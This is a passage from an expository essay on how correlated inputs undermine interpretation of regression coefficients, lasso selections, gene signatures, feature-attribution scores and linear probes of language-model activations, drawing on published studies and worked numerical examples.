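The theorems also cover correlated inputs, and they show that an outcome can have many strong predictors only if those predictors correlate with one another. In one theorem, the sum of the inputs' squared correlations with the outcome cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix. With 81 uncorrelated inputs, the average squared correlation with the outcome therefore cannot exceed 1/81, or 0.012. The superconductor inputs have a largest eigenvalue of 31.5, which raises the limit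 to 0.39. Another theorem implies that if 20 inputs each correlate with an outcome at 0.5, the average absolute correlation among them must be at least 0.21.

Tosh and colleagues are mainly interested in social psychology. A well-known experiment from 1996 reported that students walked 13 percent more slowly after unscrambling sentences that contained words associated with old age. Later researchers failed to replicate it, but Tosh and colleagues take the number at face value and imagine 100 such influences, each present or absent at random and independent of the others. The logarithm of walking speed would then have a standard deviation of

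0.5 × √100 × log(1.13) = 0.61

which means that people would routinely walk 1.8 times faster or slower for reasons they never noticed. Since they don't, something in the story has to give. The influences could interfere with one another, in which case none has a stable effect, or there could be only a few of them. Otherwise most of them must be tiny.

The theorems show that if many independent inputs matter, most of them can matter only a little. They do not show that many inputs do matter, because an outcome with three strong causes and no others also satisfies them. The crud factor suggests that in the social sciences many inputs do matter. Tosh and colleagues say that nobody can apply the theorems directly to a field of research without first modeling which inputs and outcomes its researchers might study.

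### Selecting a few inputs with the lasso

The obvious remedy is to make the formula short. The lasso does this automatically by choosing the coefficients that minimize

half the average squared error + penalty × sum of absolute coefficients

Ridge regression penalizes the square of each coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the penalty, and ridge rarely sets any coefficient to exactly zero. The lasso's penalty is proportional to the coefficient's size, even when the coefficient is tiny. A standardized input therefore enters the formula only if its covariance with the errors left by the other inputs is larger than the penalty's weight.

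This makes the choice between correlated inputs fragile. Take the two inputs from earlier, which correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.52 and 0.48 with the outcome. With a penalty of 0.1, input 1 gets a coefficient of 0.42. The covariance of input 2 with the remaining errors is then 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.42, or 0.08, which is below the penalty, so input 2 stays out. In a sample where the two correlations with the outcome are swapped, the lasso selects input 2 and drops input 1. Any penalty between about 0.01 and 0.48 gives the same selections. A reader of either formula would conclude that one input matters and the other doesn't, even though the selection depended on a difference of 0.04 between their correlations with the outcome.

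A larger sample makes this kind of accident less likely, but the lasso can select an irrelevant input even with unlimited data. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two uncorrelated inputs, and a third input has no effect but correlates at 0.6 with each of them. The third input correlates with the outcome at 0.85, compared with 0.71 for each of the real contributors, so it enters the formula first. The real contributors join it as the penalty falls, but the third input's coefficient returns to zero only when the penalty reaches zero. To be sure of avoiding this, a researcher would need to know that no irrelevant input is too predictable from the relevant ones, and checking that would require knowing which inputs are relevant.

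The same thing happens with real data. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, used the lasso to predict house values and fitted it separately to different parts of their data. The formulas were about equally accurate, but a characteristic selected for one was often missing from another. Someone who saw only one formula might have mistaken its inputs for the things that determine a house's value.

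### The illusion of sparsity

The lasso always selects fairly few inputs if the penalty is high enough, so a short list is poor evidence that the relation is sparse. Giannone and colleagues built a model to estimate the degree of sparsity from the data. It assumes that each coefficient is zero with some probability, and otherwise comes from a normal distribution centered on zero. Both the proportion of non-zero coefficients and the spread of that distribution are treated as unknown. The model can therefore avoid overfitting by leaving inputs out, as the lasso does, or by keeping them all and shrinking their coefficients, as ridge regression does. Before it is fitted to the data, it gives every proportion of non-zero coefficients the same probability.

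They applied it to six well-known economic datasets.

| Outcome | Possible inputs | Observations | Most probable proportion of non-zero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | close to zero |
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | about 23 percent |
| Returns of individual US stocks | 144 | about 1.4 million | intermediate |
| Return of the US stock market over Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | 100 percent, but with little certainty |
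| Economic growth of countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | at or near 100 percent |
| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | at or near 100 percent |

Only the murder data gave a clearly sparse result. One input, the square of income, appeared in 65 percent of the formulas the model sampled, and every other input appeared in about 10 percent or fewer. For industrial production, 23 percent of the inputs would be about 30, but the data do not identify which 30. No input was consistently left out. Giannone and colleagues suggest that collinearity may be part of the reason, since many inputs carry similar information.

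Except for murder rates, limiting the formulas to five or ten inputs also generally made predictions for new data worse, and using only the best short formula usually made them worse still. In simulations where all 100 inputs mattered, the lasso kept far too few of them. When an effect is spread over many inputs, most coefficients are small, and the lasso sets them to zero even though together they predict a good deal.

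Supporters of sparse methods make a practical argument called the "bet on sparsity". With few cases and many inputs, nobody can estimate a dense set of coefficients accurately, so a researcher may as well assume that most of them are zero. That may be reasonable for someone who needs an estimate and has no other information, but a researcher who has assumed sparsity cannot then present the resulting short list of inputs as a discovery. Giannone and colleagues show that clearer patterns of important inputs appear in their data when they assume in advance that only a few inputs matter.

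Giannone and colleagues' own result also depends on the assumption that the non-zero coefficients are normally distributed. Fava and Lopes (2021) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that the estimated pattern of sparsity is sensitive to this choice. Giannone and colleagues had tested the assumption in simulations where the coefficients followed other distributions, and their method still came close to the true proportion of non-zero coefficients. They concede that if a few relevant inputs correlate strongly with many irrelevant ones, the method may report a dense relation when the true one is sparse, because a combination of the irrelevant inputs can stand in for the relevant ones. They doubt that this is an error, since both formulas contain the same information. They are right about prediction, but the difference is important to a researcher who wants to know what causes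 growth or crime. The six datasets are therefore stronger evidence for distrusting short formulas than for concluding that the underlying relations are dense.

### Breast cancer genes

In the early 2000s, several groups used the activity of thousands of genes in breast tumors to predict which patients would do badly. Each group published a "signature", a list of the genes its formula used. The signatures predicted well but had almost no genes in common. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared only 17.

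Differences in patients and equipment do not explain the groups' disagreement. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) showed this by reanalyzing one of the datasets with its original method. Laura van 't Veer's team had ranked the genes by their correlation with outcome in 78 patients, built a formula from the top 70 genes and tested it on 19 other patients. Ein-Dor and colleagues built further formulas from the genes ranked 71 to 140, 141 to 210 and so on. Seven of these predicted as well as the original, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770. Nineteen test patients allow only a crude comparison, but the result held up when they divided the patients at random 1,000 times. In more than 70 percent of the divisions, at least one lower-ranked set did as well as the top 70.

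The top 70 genes also depended on which patients were included. Any two random draws of 77 of the 96 patients had at least 58 patients in common, yet their lists shared only about 34 of 70 genes on average. With a method that better imitates drawing new patients, the lists shared about 12.

Ein-Dor and colleagues found that 1,234 of the 5,852 genes they examined had a detectable correlation with outcome, and that the correlations were close together. The leading genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, while the sampling error with 77 patients was about 0.1, so a gene near the top in one group of patients can easily rank in the hundreds in another. They conclude that a gene's rank is weak evidence of its importance in the disease, and that researchers looking for treatment targets should consider all the genes related to survival.

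As samples grow, predictions become consistent long before the lists of top genes do. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight datasets with 1,372 patients. Lists of the 100 best genes from two random samples of 100 patients overlapped by 1.3 percent on average. With 600 patients the overlap was still only 16.6 percent, even though two such samples would have about 260 patients in common. Formulas fitted to different samples of 200 patients gave the same prediction for 91 percent of test patients. Even with 500 patients, the best average error rate was about 35 percent, so the formulas largely made the same errors.

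The piranha theorems show that if genes are uncorrelated with one another, their squared correlations with an outcome can add up to at most 1. If 70 genes each correlate with the outcome at 0.3 or more, the sum is at least 6.3, so the genes must carry a good deal of overlapping information.

In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested three gene signatures that have no apparent connection with cancer. These reflect how laughing after a meal affects blood cells, where on the body skin cells are located, and how social defeat affects the brains of mice. All three were significantly associated with survival among 295 breast cancer patients. Venet and colleagues then compared 47 published cancer signatures with random sets of the same number of genes, using 1,000 sets for each signature. Only 18 of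 the 47 predicted survival better than the best 5 percent of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Of the random sets with more than 100 genes, over 90 percent were significantly associated with survival.

The common element was proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. Venet and colleagues measured it with an index built from the 131 genes whose activity in healthy tissue most closely follows that of PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells. More than half of the genes they examined in the tumors correlated with this index. They then replaced each gene's activity with the part the index could not predict, the same kind of remainder that determines a least-squares coefficient. Most of the association between the signatures and survival disappeared, although a few signatures remained strongly associated with survival.

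This accounts for the success of random sets and the disagreement between published lists. Suppose each gene correlates with proliferation at only 0.45 because its measurements contain a lot of independent noise. The average of any 70 such genes correlates with proliferation at about 0.97, because the noise cancels out, as in Wilks's theorem. It hardly matters which 70 genes a formula uses, so chance largely decides which ones end up on the list.

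*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures had fairly weak associations with survival, and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It argues that a signature with a real biological basis should also predict outcomes in other groups, where a random one would fail. The objection is fair for those three signatures. But Venet and colleagues repeated the main comparison in a second group of 380 to 393 patients, depending on the outcome measured, where even fewer of the published signatures (about 30 percent) beat the best 5 percent of random sets.

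Random gene sets predict outcomes better in some datasets and diseases than in others. *Intrinsic bias in breast cancer gene expression data sets* reports that they were much less successful in one breast cancer dataset than in others. For pancreatic cancer, *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a test of more than five million random signatures. Only 1,138 of them, fewer than one in 4,000, were significantly associated with outcome in each of three groups of patients, and none of these remained significant in a fourth. Breast cancer may therefore be an extreme case, in which one process is reflected in an unusually large part of the genome.

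Venet and colleagues stress that the signatures can still help doctors with prediction, and that they have not shown that proliferation drives the cancer. Their results undermine a common argument in cancer research, where a team studies a mechanism in mice or cell cultures, finds genes that respond to it, and infers from those genes' association with survival that the mechanism matters in patients. Since most sets of genes are associated with survival, finding another one that is gives only weak evidence for the mechanism.

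### Polygenic scores

The cancer formulas use many genes, but one sentence about dividing cells sums up much of what they measure. Other formulas with many inputs have no such summary. A polygenic score predicts a trait from a person's DNA by counting the copies of each of many genetic variants, multiplying each count by a coefficient and adding the results. Height is the best-studied example. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo and colleagues (2022) analyzed data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height. Together these account for about 40 percent of the variance in height among people of European ancestry, an average of 0.003 percent each, so ten typical variants account for less than a thousandth of what the score explains.

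Correlation between variants also makes the score harder to interpret. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a variant in the score may have no effect of its own and predict height only because a nearby variant affects it. These correlations differ between populations, which is probably one reason the same variants account for only about 10 to 20 percent of the variance in height among people of other ancestries.

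## Dividing the credit for a prediction among correlated inputs

Analysts who distrust coefficients often report importance scores, or attributions, instead. These give each input a share of a model's accuracy or of a single prediction, and they work for any kind of model, including neural networks, which have no simple coefficients. But when two inputs carry nearly the same information, as neighboring genetic variants often do, the data still do not determine how to divide the credit between them.

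### Four scores

The *drop score* is the R-squared lost when an analyst removes an input and refits the formula to the others.

The *shuffle score* is the drop in R-squared when the analyst keeps the fitted formula but randomly reorders one input's values across cases. Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

Lloyd Shapley devised the *Shapley share* in 1953, in game theory, to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, refits the formula after each addition and records the gain in R-squared. An input's gain depends on which inputs entered before it, so its share is its average gain over all possible orders. The shares add up to the R-squared of the full formula.

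*Shapley scores for single predictions* apply the same averaging to one case. The analyst starts from the average prediction, reveals the case's inputs one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes. The scores add up to the difference between the case's prediction and the average prediction. The best-known version is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

The two inputs from earlier correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.5 and 0.3 with the outcome. Alone, the first has an R-squared of 0.25 and the second 0.09. Together they have an R-squared of 0.278, and their coefficients in the joint formula are 0.72 and −0.28.

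| Score | Calculation for input 1 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.278 − 0.090 | 0.188 | 0.028 |
| Shuffle | 2 × 0.722² | 1.043 | 0.154 |
| Shapley share | average of 0.250 and 0.188 | 0.219 | 0.059 |

The shuffle scores follow from a theorem in Hooker and Mentch (2019), *Please Stop Permuting Features*. In a least-squares formula, the expected score is twice the squared coefficient times the input's variance. The factor is two because the difference between two unrelated values of an input has twice the variance of one value. Input 1's score is larger than the formula's whole R-squared because, after shuffling, the formula predicts the outcome less accurately than the outcome's mean would.

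Input 2 has a negative coefficient but positive scores. None of the three scores can be negative here, because adding an input never lowers the R-squared of a least-squares fit and a squared coefficient is never negative. The Shapley share of 0.059 is the average of the 0.090 that input 2 explains alone, where its coefficient is positive, and the 0.028 that it adds when input 1 is already in the formula, where its coefficient is negative. The share alone does not show that the coefficient's sign differs between the two formulas.

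Shapley shares reduce the instability that collinearity causes. The two inputs that correlate at 0.95 have coefficients of 0.66 and −0.14 in one sample. Their shuffle scores are 0.86 and 0.04, but their Shapley shares are 0.16 and 0.12. In the other sample, the coefficients trade places, and so do the scores. The ranking still reverses, but the Shapley shares at least show that the two inputs are about equally useful.

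### What happens when an input has a copy

Now suppose the dataset contains input 1 twice, perhaps as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. This duplication changes the scores but not the predictions or the total R-squared.

| Score | Each copy of input 1 | Both copies added up | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Shuffle, if the copies have equal coefficients | 0.261 | 0.522 | 0.154 |
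| Shapley share | 0.115 | 0.229 | 0.049 |

Removing one copy doesn't make the predictions worse, so someone who reads the drop scores as importance would conclude that the most useful measurement is worthless. The shuffle scores depend on how the fitting procedure splits the coefficient of 0.72 between the copies, which least squares does not determine. Ridge regression with a tiny penalty splits it equally, and each copy then scores a quarter of what input 1 scored before. If one copy has the whole coefficient, the scores are 1.043 and 0.

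The Shapley shares of the copies look sensible, but input 2 has lost a sixth of its share even though its relation to the outcome has not changed. Input 2 gains 0.090 in orders where it enters before every copy of input 1, and 0.028 in the others. It comes first in half of the orders with one copy, a third with two copies, and a tenth with nine, which brings its share down to 0.034. Shapley shares therefore depend partly on how many versions of each quantity the researchers happened to record.

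Scoring the copies as a single group solves the problem for exact duplicates. When inputs only partly overlap, the analyst has to decide which ones to group, and the scores depend on that decision.

### Shuffling tests the model on impossible cases

Shuffling one input breaks its connection with the others. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men, and the score depends on what the model predicts for them, even though the training data included no such cases.

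For a linear formula, this affects only the interpretation, because the formula responds to an input in the same way everywhere. Flexible models can behave differently outside the range of their training data. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten inputs. Only inputs 1 and 2 were correlated, at about 0.9, and they had the same true coefficient as inputs 3, 4 and 5. Random forests and neural networks ranked inputs 1 and 2 above those three, and often above an input with a larger coefficient. Linear formulas ranked all the inputs correctly.

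A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depends on input 1 alone, but input 2 is closely correlated with it. A decision tree predicts by averaging the outcomes of the training cases it groups with the new case. Shuffling input 2 creates some cases with a high input 1 and a low input 2, a combination that hardly any training cases have. Some trees group such a case with training cases where both inputs are high, and other trees group it with cases where both are low. Changing input 2 therefore changes the forest's prediction, so input 2 appears to matter.

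Hooker and Mentch also compared scores for a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled its values and kept the same forest, but as quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled values.

One remedy is to replace an input's values only with values that are plausible given the case's other inputs. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach. One of their methods uses knockoffs, artificial versions of an input that keep its correlations with the other inputs but add no information about the outcome.

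Restricted shuffling avoids impossible combinations such as pregnant men, but its score measures how much an input adds to what the others already provide, rather than how strongly the formula responds to that input. Hooker and Mentch prove that, in a linear formula, this score is about twice the drop score. In the example, it is 0.376 for input 1 and 0.056 for input 2. An input with an exact copy scores zero, because the copy leaves it only one plausible value.

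### Conditional and interventional Shapley scores

Shapley scores for single predictions involve the same choice. The analyst has to calculate an expected prediction while some inputs are still hidden, commonly in one of two ways. The *interventional* version fills in the hidden inputs with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the revealed inputs. The *conditional* version uses values typical of cases that share the revealed inputs.

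Take a case where both standardized inputs equal 1. The prediction is 0.72 − 0.28, or 0.44, and the average prediction is 0.

In the interventional version, each hidden input is 0 on average, so revealing input 1 always adds 0.72 and revealing input 2 always subtracts 0.28. For any linear formula, each input's score is its coefficient times the input's difference from its mean, so the scores have all the problems of the coefficients.

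In the conditional version, input 2 has an expected value of 0.8 when input 1 is 1, so revealing input 1 first raises the expected prediction to 0.72 − 0.28 × 0.8, or 0.50. Revealing input 2 then lowers it to 0.44. In the other order, revealing input 2 raises the expected prediction to 0.30, and revealing input 1 raises it by another 0.14. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders gives input 1 a score of 0.32 and input 2 a score of 0.12.

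Input 2 thus scores −0.28 in one version and +0.12 in the other, for the same formula and case. The interventional score describes how the formula uses the input. The conditional score describes what someone could infer about the prediction from learning the input's value, including what can be inferred through its correlation with the other inputs.

An auditor might care about either. Suppose a lending formula uses income but not sex, and men in the data earn more on average. The interventional score for sex is zero, which is correct if the auditor wants to know whether the formula uses sex. The conditional score is usually not zero, which helps if the auditor wants to know whether men and women tend to receive different predictions. Critics such as Dominik Janzing and colleagues object that conditional scores can give a large share of the credit to an input the model ignores. That is a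 serious fault in a description of the model, but not in a description of how its predictions vary across the population. Interventional scores are also flawed, because computing them involves evaluating the model on the same impossible combinations of inputs as shuffling does.

Lundberg and Lee proposed defining SHAP values with conditional expectations but approximated these by treating the inputs as independent, which gives the interventional version. A reader who sees only the term "SHAP values" in a report may therefore not know whether they are conditional or interventional.

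### Where the signal lies in brain recordings

Neuroscientists train "decoding" models to infer from brain recordings what a person is doing or perceiving, and they commonly read a large weight as a sign that the corresponding brain area is involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

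In one of their examples, a model uses two measurement channels to tell apart two experimental conditions. The average of channel 1 differs between the conditions, but the average of channel 2 doesn't, so channel 2 contains no information about the condition by itself. The best linear model still gives it twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 2 is a suppressor: the noise in channel 1 tends to be −2 times the noise in channel 2, so adding twice channel 2 cancels much of the noise in channel 1. This raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92.

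Their remedy is to convert the weights into a "pattern", which shows how strongly each channel reflects the signal that the model extracts:

pattern value of a channel = its covariance with the model's output / variance of the output

Channel 2 has a covariance of −0.30 with channel 1 and a variance of 0.15. Its covariance with the output, channel 1 + 2 × channel 2, is therefore −0.30 + 2 × 0.15, which is zero. The pattern correctly shows the signal only in channel 1.

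Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The patterns correlated with the true distribution of the signal at 0.96 to 0.99. The weights correlated with it at only 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. The weights were also consistently large in one corner that contained no signal, so a significance test would have wrongly indicated that there was signal there.

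The patterns help less than one might conclude from these figures. Least-squares errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, so an input's covariance with the predictions equals its covariance with the outcome. In the two-input example, the transformation turns the coefficients of 0.72 and −0.28 back into the inputs' separate correlations with the outcome, 0.50 and 0.30, apart from a common factor. The researcher could have calculated these correlations without fitting a joint formula. In the simulations, the plain covariance of each channel with the condition did as well as the patterns.

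The transformation is more useful when there is no outcome to correlate with. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from the scalp recordings of a resting person, using a method that searches for strong oscillations and needs no labels. A single electrical source in the brain could account for each pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights.

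A pattern is limited by the quality of the signal that the model extracts. It also cannot separate brain processes that occur together, because a channel that records one will correlate with the other, so the surgeon would still need to know which process matters.

### Testing scores on inputs without a signal

Suppressors are convenient for testing attribution methods because researchers can build data in which they know that an input is unrelated to the outcome. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) generated 64-pixel images in two classes. The class affected only pixels on the left. A distracting pattern affected the upper left and upper right corners, so a linear model could use the upper right pixels to remove the pattern from the upper left ones.

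They then measured the chance that a random pixel related to the class would score higher than a random unrelated one. A perfect method reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. When the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification, Haufe's patterns came close to 1. SHAP did moderately well. Shuffling stayed near 0.6, as did LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single case. Some methods, including shuffling, gave the useless upper right corner more importance than the lower left corner, where the signal was undisturbed.

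*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives exact importance scores for a model with one informative input and one suppressor. Shuffling, LIME and both versions of Shapley scores for single predictions give the suppressor some importance.

The conditional version can give credit to an input whose value is exactly average. Suppose that in the earlier formula A − B, where B is the noise in A, signal and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. When A is 2 and B is 0, the interventional scores for A and B are 2 and 0, while the conditional scores are 1.5 and 0.5. B gets credit because learning that there was no noise shows that the high reading of A was all signal.

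Wilming and colleagues also report that Shapley shares of R-squared give the suppressor, B, zero credit. This is true only of a shortcut that keeps the full formula's coefficients and multiplies each by its input's correlation with the outcome. If the analyst instead refits the formula for each set of inputs, B gets a share of 0.25, the average of the 0 it explains alone and the 0.5 it adds to A. The two procedures also disagree in the two-input example, where the shortcut gives input 2 a share of −0.08 and refitting gives it 0.06.

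Whether credit for a suppressor is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Both studies count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, so any method that accurately reports the model's use of B must fail their tests. The tests are good evidence against reading a high score as a sign that an input is related to the outcome, as doctors and scientists often do, but they do not show that the scores misdescribe the model.

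*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* extends Haufe's approach to individual predictions of non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near one case with a linear formula, then converts the formula's weights into a pattern. On a benchmark with known suppressors, PatternLocal gave high scores to fewer of them than other methods did.

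A more recent experiment raises doubts about whether some scores describe even the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half the dogs and half the cats, and in a third it never appeared.

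The networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. The chance that they would rate a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture fell from 92 to 79 percent when the watermark was no longer a clue. But five popular attribution methods gave the watermarked area high importance for all the networks, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variance in this importance, while the training set explained at most 3 percent. A simple edge-detecting filter with no access to the network produced similar maps.

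The watermark did slightly disturb the networks that had never seen one, so their high scores are not entirely wrong. But an engineer could not have used the scores to tell which networks had learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues suggest re-examining earlier cases in which an attribution method seemed to expose such a shortcut, because the method might have highlighted the same area even if the network had not learned it.

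### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what users can infer from scores for single predictions. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction over some baseline, such as the training data.
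- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case. Conditional Shapley scores lack linearity when inputs are correlated, as the two-input example shows, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them.

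The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. The possible models must be varied enough that any behavior near the case can occur with very different behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to know from an input's score whether the model behaves in one way or another near the case, for example whether the prediction rises or falls as the input increases. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognizing a rise and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognizing a fall, each for the least favorable model. Then, however the user interprets the score,

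specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so the score gives no better guarantee than guessing.

A model with one input shows why. Suppose the input is income, the average prediction is a 50 percent chance of repayment, and the model predicts 60 percent for one applicant. Completeness then requires a score of +10 points for income. That score depends only on the 60 and the 50, so it would be the same whether a slightly higher income raised or lowered the applicant's prediction. The proof extends this idea by constructing a model for any combination of score and behavior near the case.

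This result concerns the worst case, so the scores could still work well for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which way to change an input, and whether the prediction was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On the five tabular datasets, the model's slope at the case being explained sometimes did much better, but on the three image datasets no method did much better than chance.

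Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. That inference is not valid in general. They recommend instead changing the inputs and recording what the model predicts. For ten inputs and a model whose predictions cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 predictions are enough to detect more than 90 percent of the sensitivities that matter, with no false alarms.

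The theorem does not require correlated inputs, and it does not apply to linear formulas. In a linear formula, dividing an input's interventional score by its distance from the mean gives the input's coefficient, which describes how the formula's output changes with that input everywhere. Correlated inputs cause a separate difficulty, which arises even when the formula's behavior is fully known.

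### Matching the score to the question

Defenders of importance scores can reply that each score is sound if the analyst first states the question it is meant to answer. Most of the disagreements above are between correct answers to different questions.

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How much accuracy would we lose if we stopped measuring this input? | drop score |
| How much does this linear formula's accuracy depend on the input, if the others stay as they are? | shuffle score |
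| How does the input's value enter this applicant's score in a linear formula? | interventional Shapley score |
| What does the input's value tell us about the likely prediction? | conditional Shapley score |
| Does the input, on its own, vary with the outcome? | correlation with the outcome, or Haufe's pattern |

The reply is convincing for these five. It is weaker for the Shapley share of R-squared, because few decisions depend on an average over all orders. A hospital that already records input 1 would gain 0.028 in R-squared by adding input 2, and a hospital that records neither input would gain 0.090. The Shapley share is the average of these, 0.059, which is not what either hospital would gain. The share is still a reasonable convention for someone who needs parts that add up to the total, as when several data suppliers divide a payment.

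These scores also don't measure the effect of changing an input in the world. In the breakfast example, carbohydrates have a drop score of 0.17, even though one breakfast does not cause diabetes.

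## The same difficulty inside neural networks

The inputs discussed so far have been measured quantities, but most calculations inside a neural network take their inputs from earlier calculations. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to later layers. A language model computes thousands of activations for each token (a word or part of a word), and many of them are correlated because they are computed from the same text and the same earlier layers. A neuron's sum is therefore a linear formula with many correlated inputs.

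In a neural network, as in least squares, very different weights can give almost the same sum when some combination of the inputs hardly varies. This is true however the weights were found. The formulas for sampling error do not apply to networks, because they assume least squares and a fixed list of inputs. Training a network changes the weights and the activations together, and it need not end at a single best solution.

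### Linear probes

Researchers test whether a network's activations carry information about a concept by fitting a linear probe, a linear formula that predicts the concept from the activations. A probe is an ordinary regression, usually a logistic one, so collinearity affects it as it does any other regression. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations, but that direction may not be the network's own representation of the concept.

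Suppose a concept raises activation 1 by 1 and activation 2 by 0.5 on average. Apart from this effect, each activation has a variance of 1, and the two correlate at 0.9. The best probe then has weights in the proportion 0.55 to −0.40. Activation 2 gets a negative weight even though the concept raises it, because subtracting it cancels noise in activation 1. If the activations are normally distributed and half the cases contain the concept, this probe classifies about 75 percent of cases correctly. A probe that weights the activations by 1 and 0.5, the concept's average effects on them, classifies only about two-thirds correctly, but its weights describe what the concept does to the activations.

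Researchers compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In this example the cosine is 0.46. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found even lower values in real models. They recorded a language model's activations at each token while it wrote out its reasoning on a problem, then copied them, one token at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Some of the copied activations made the model answer correctly. The researchers then used probes to distinguish the activations that produced correct answers from the rest, on 25 tasks and at three layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

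The probes worked well. At the layers used for the main results, they scored a random successful activation above a random unsuccessful one an average of 84 percent of the time for Llama and 80 percent for Qwen. But the median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern, which was computed with the transformation Haufe and colleagues proposed for brain recordings, was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. These cosines are well above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, but reading the weights as a picture of the concept would still be badly misleading. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the average successful and unsuccessful activations, with a median cosine of 0.99, close to what the algebra of least squares requires.

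The weights were also less stable. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions. Even so, the least similar pair had a median cosine similarity of only 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen.

The problem gets worse with less data. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes with 2,049 parameters and 64 training examples. The weights of such a probe can change in at least 1,984 directions without affecting its score on any training example. The study therefore refits each probe to 200 random resamples and treats its direction as stable only if the average cosine with the original exceeds 0.8. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some probes of a maze-solving network were 78 to 85 percent accurate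 even though their directions changed from one random seed to the next. It describes the directions of probes for some other maze properties, such as walls and the optimal path, as stable, although their cosines were 0.47 to 0.79. There is no agreed standard for how similar two directions must be to count as stable.

Accuracy cannot determine which direction to use. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probe weights and directions built by contrasting groups of activations pointed different ways in Llama 3.1 8B, yet both sorted three kinds of failure on medical questions with about 51 percent accuracy, against 35 percent for a random control. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) seems right to use the two kinds of direction for different purposes. It measures accuracy with a direction corrected for the correlations among activations, and traces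 how the concept arises in the network with the plain difference in averages.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also built their interventions from averages. For each question, they subtracted half the average unsuccessful activation from the average successful one, then turned a single activation vector to point in the resulting direction before the model answered. This raised the accuracy of immediate answers from 46 to 85 percent in Llama and from 52 to 86 percent in Qwen. They needed the correct answers to construct these directions, so the experiment shows what the activations can cause, but the method can't be used to answer new questions. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the gain disappeared.

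### Sparse autoencoders and the random seed

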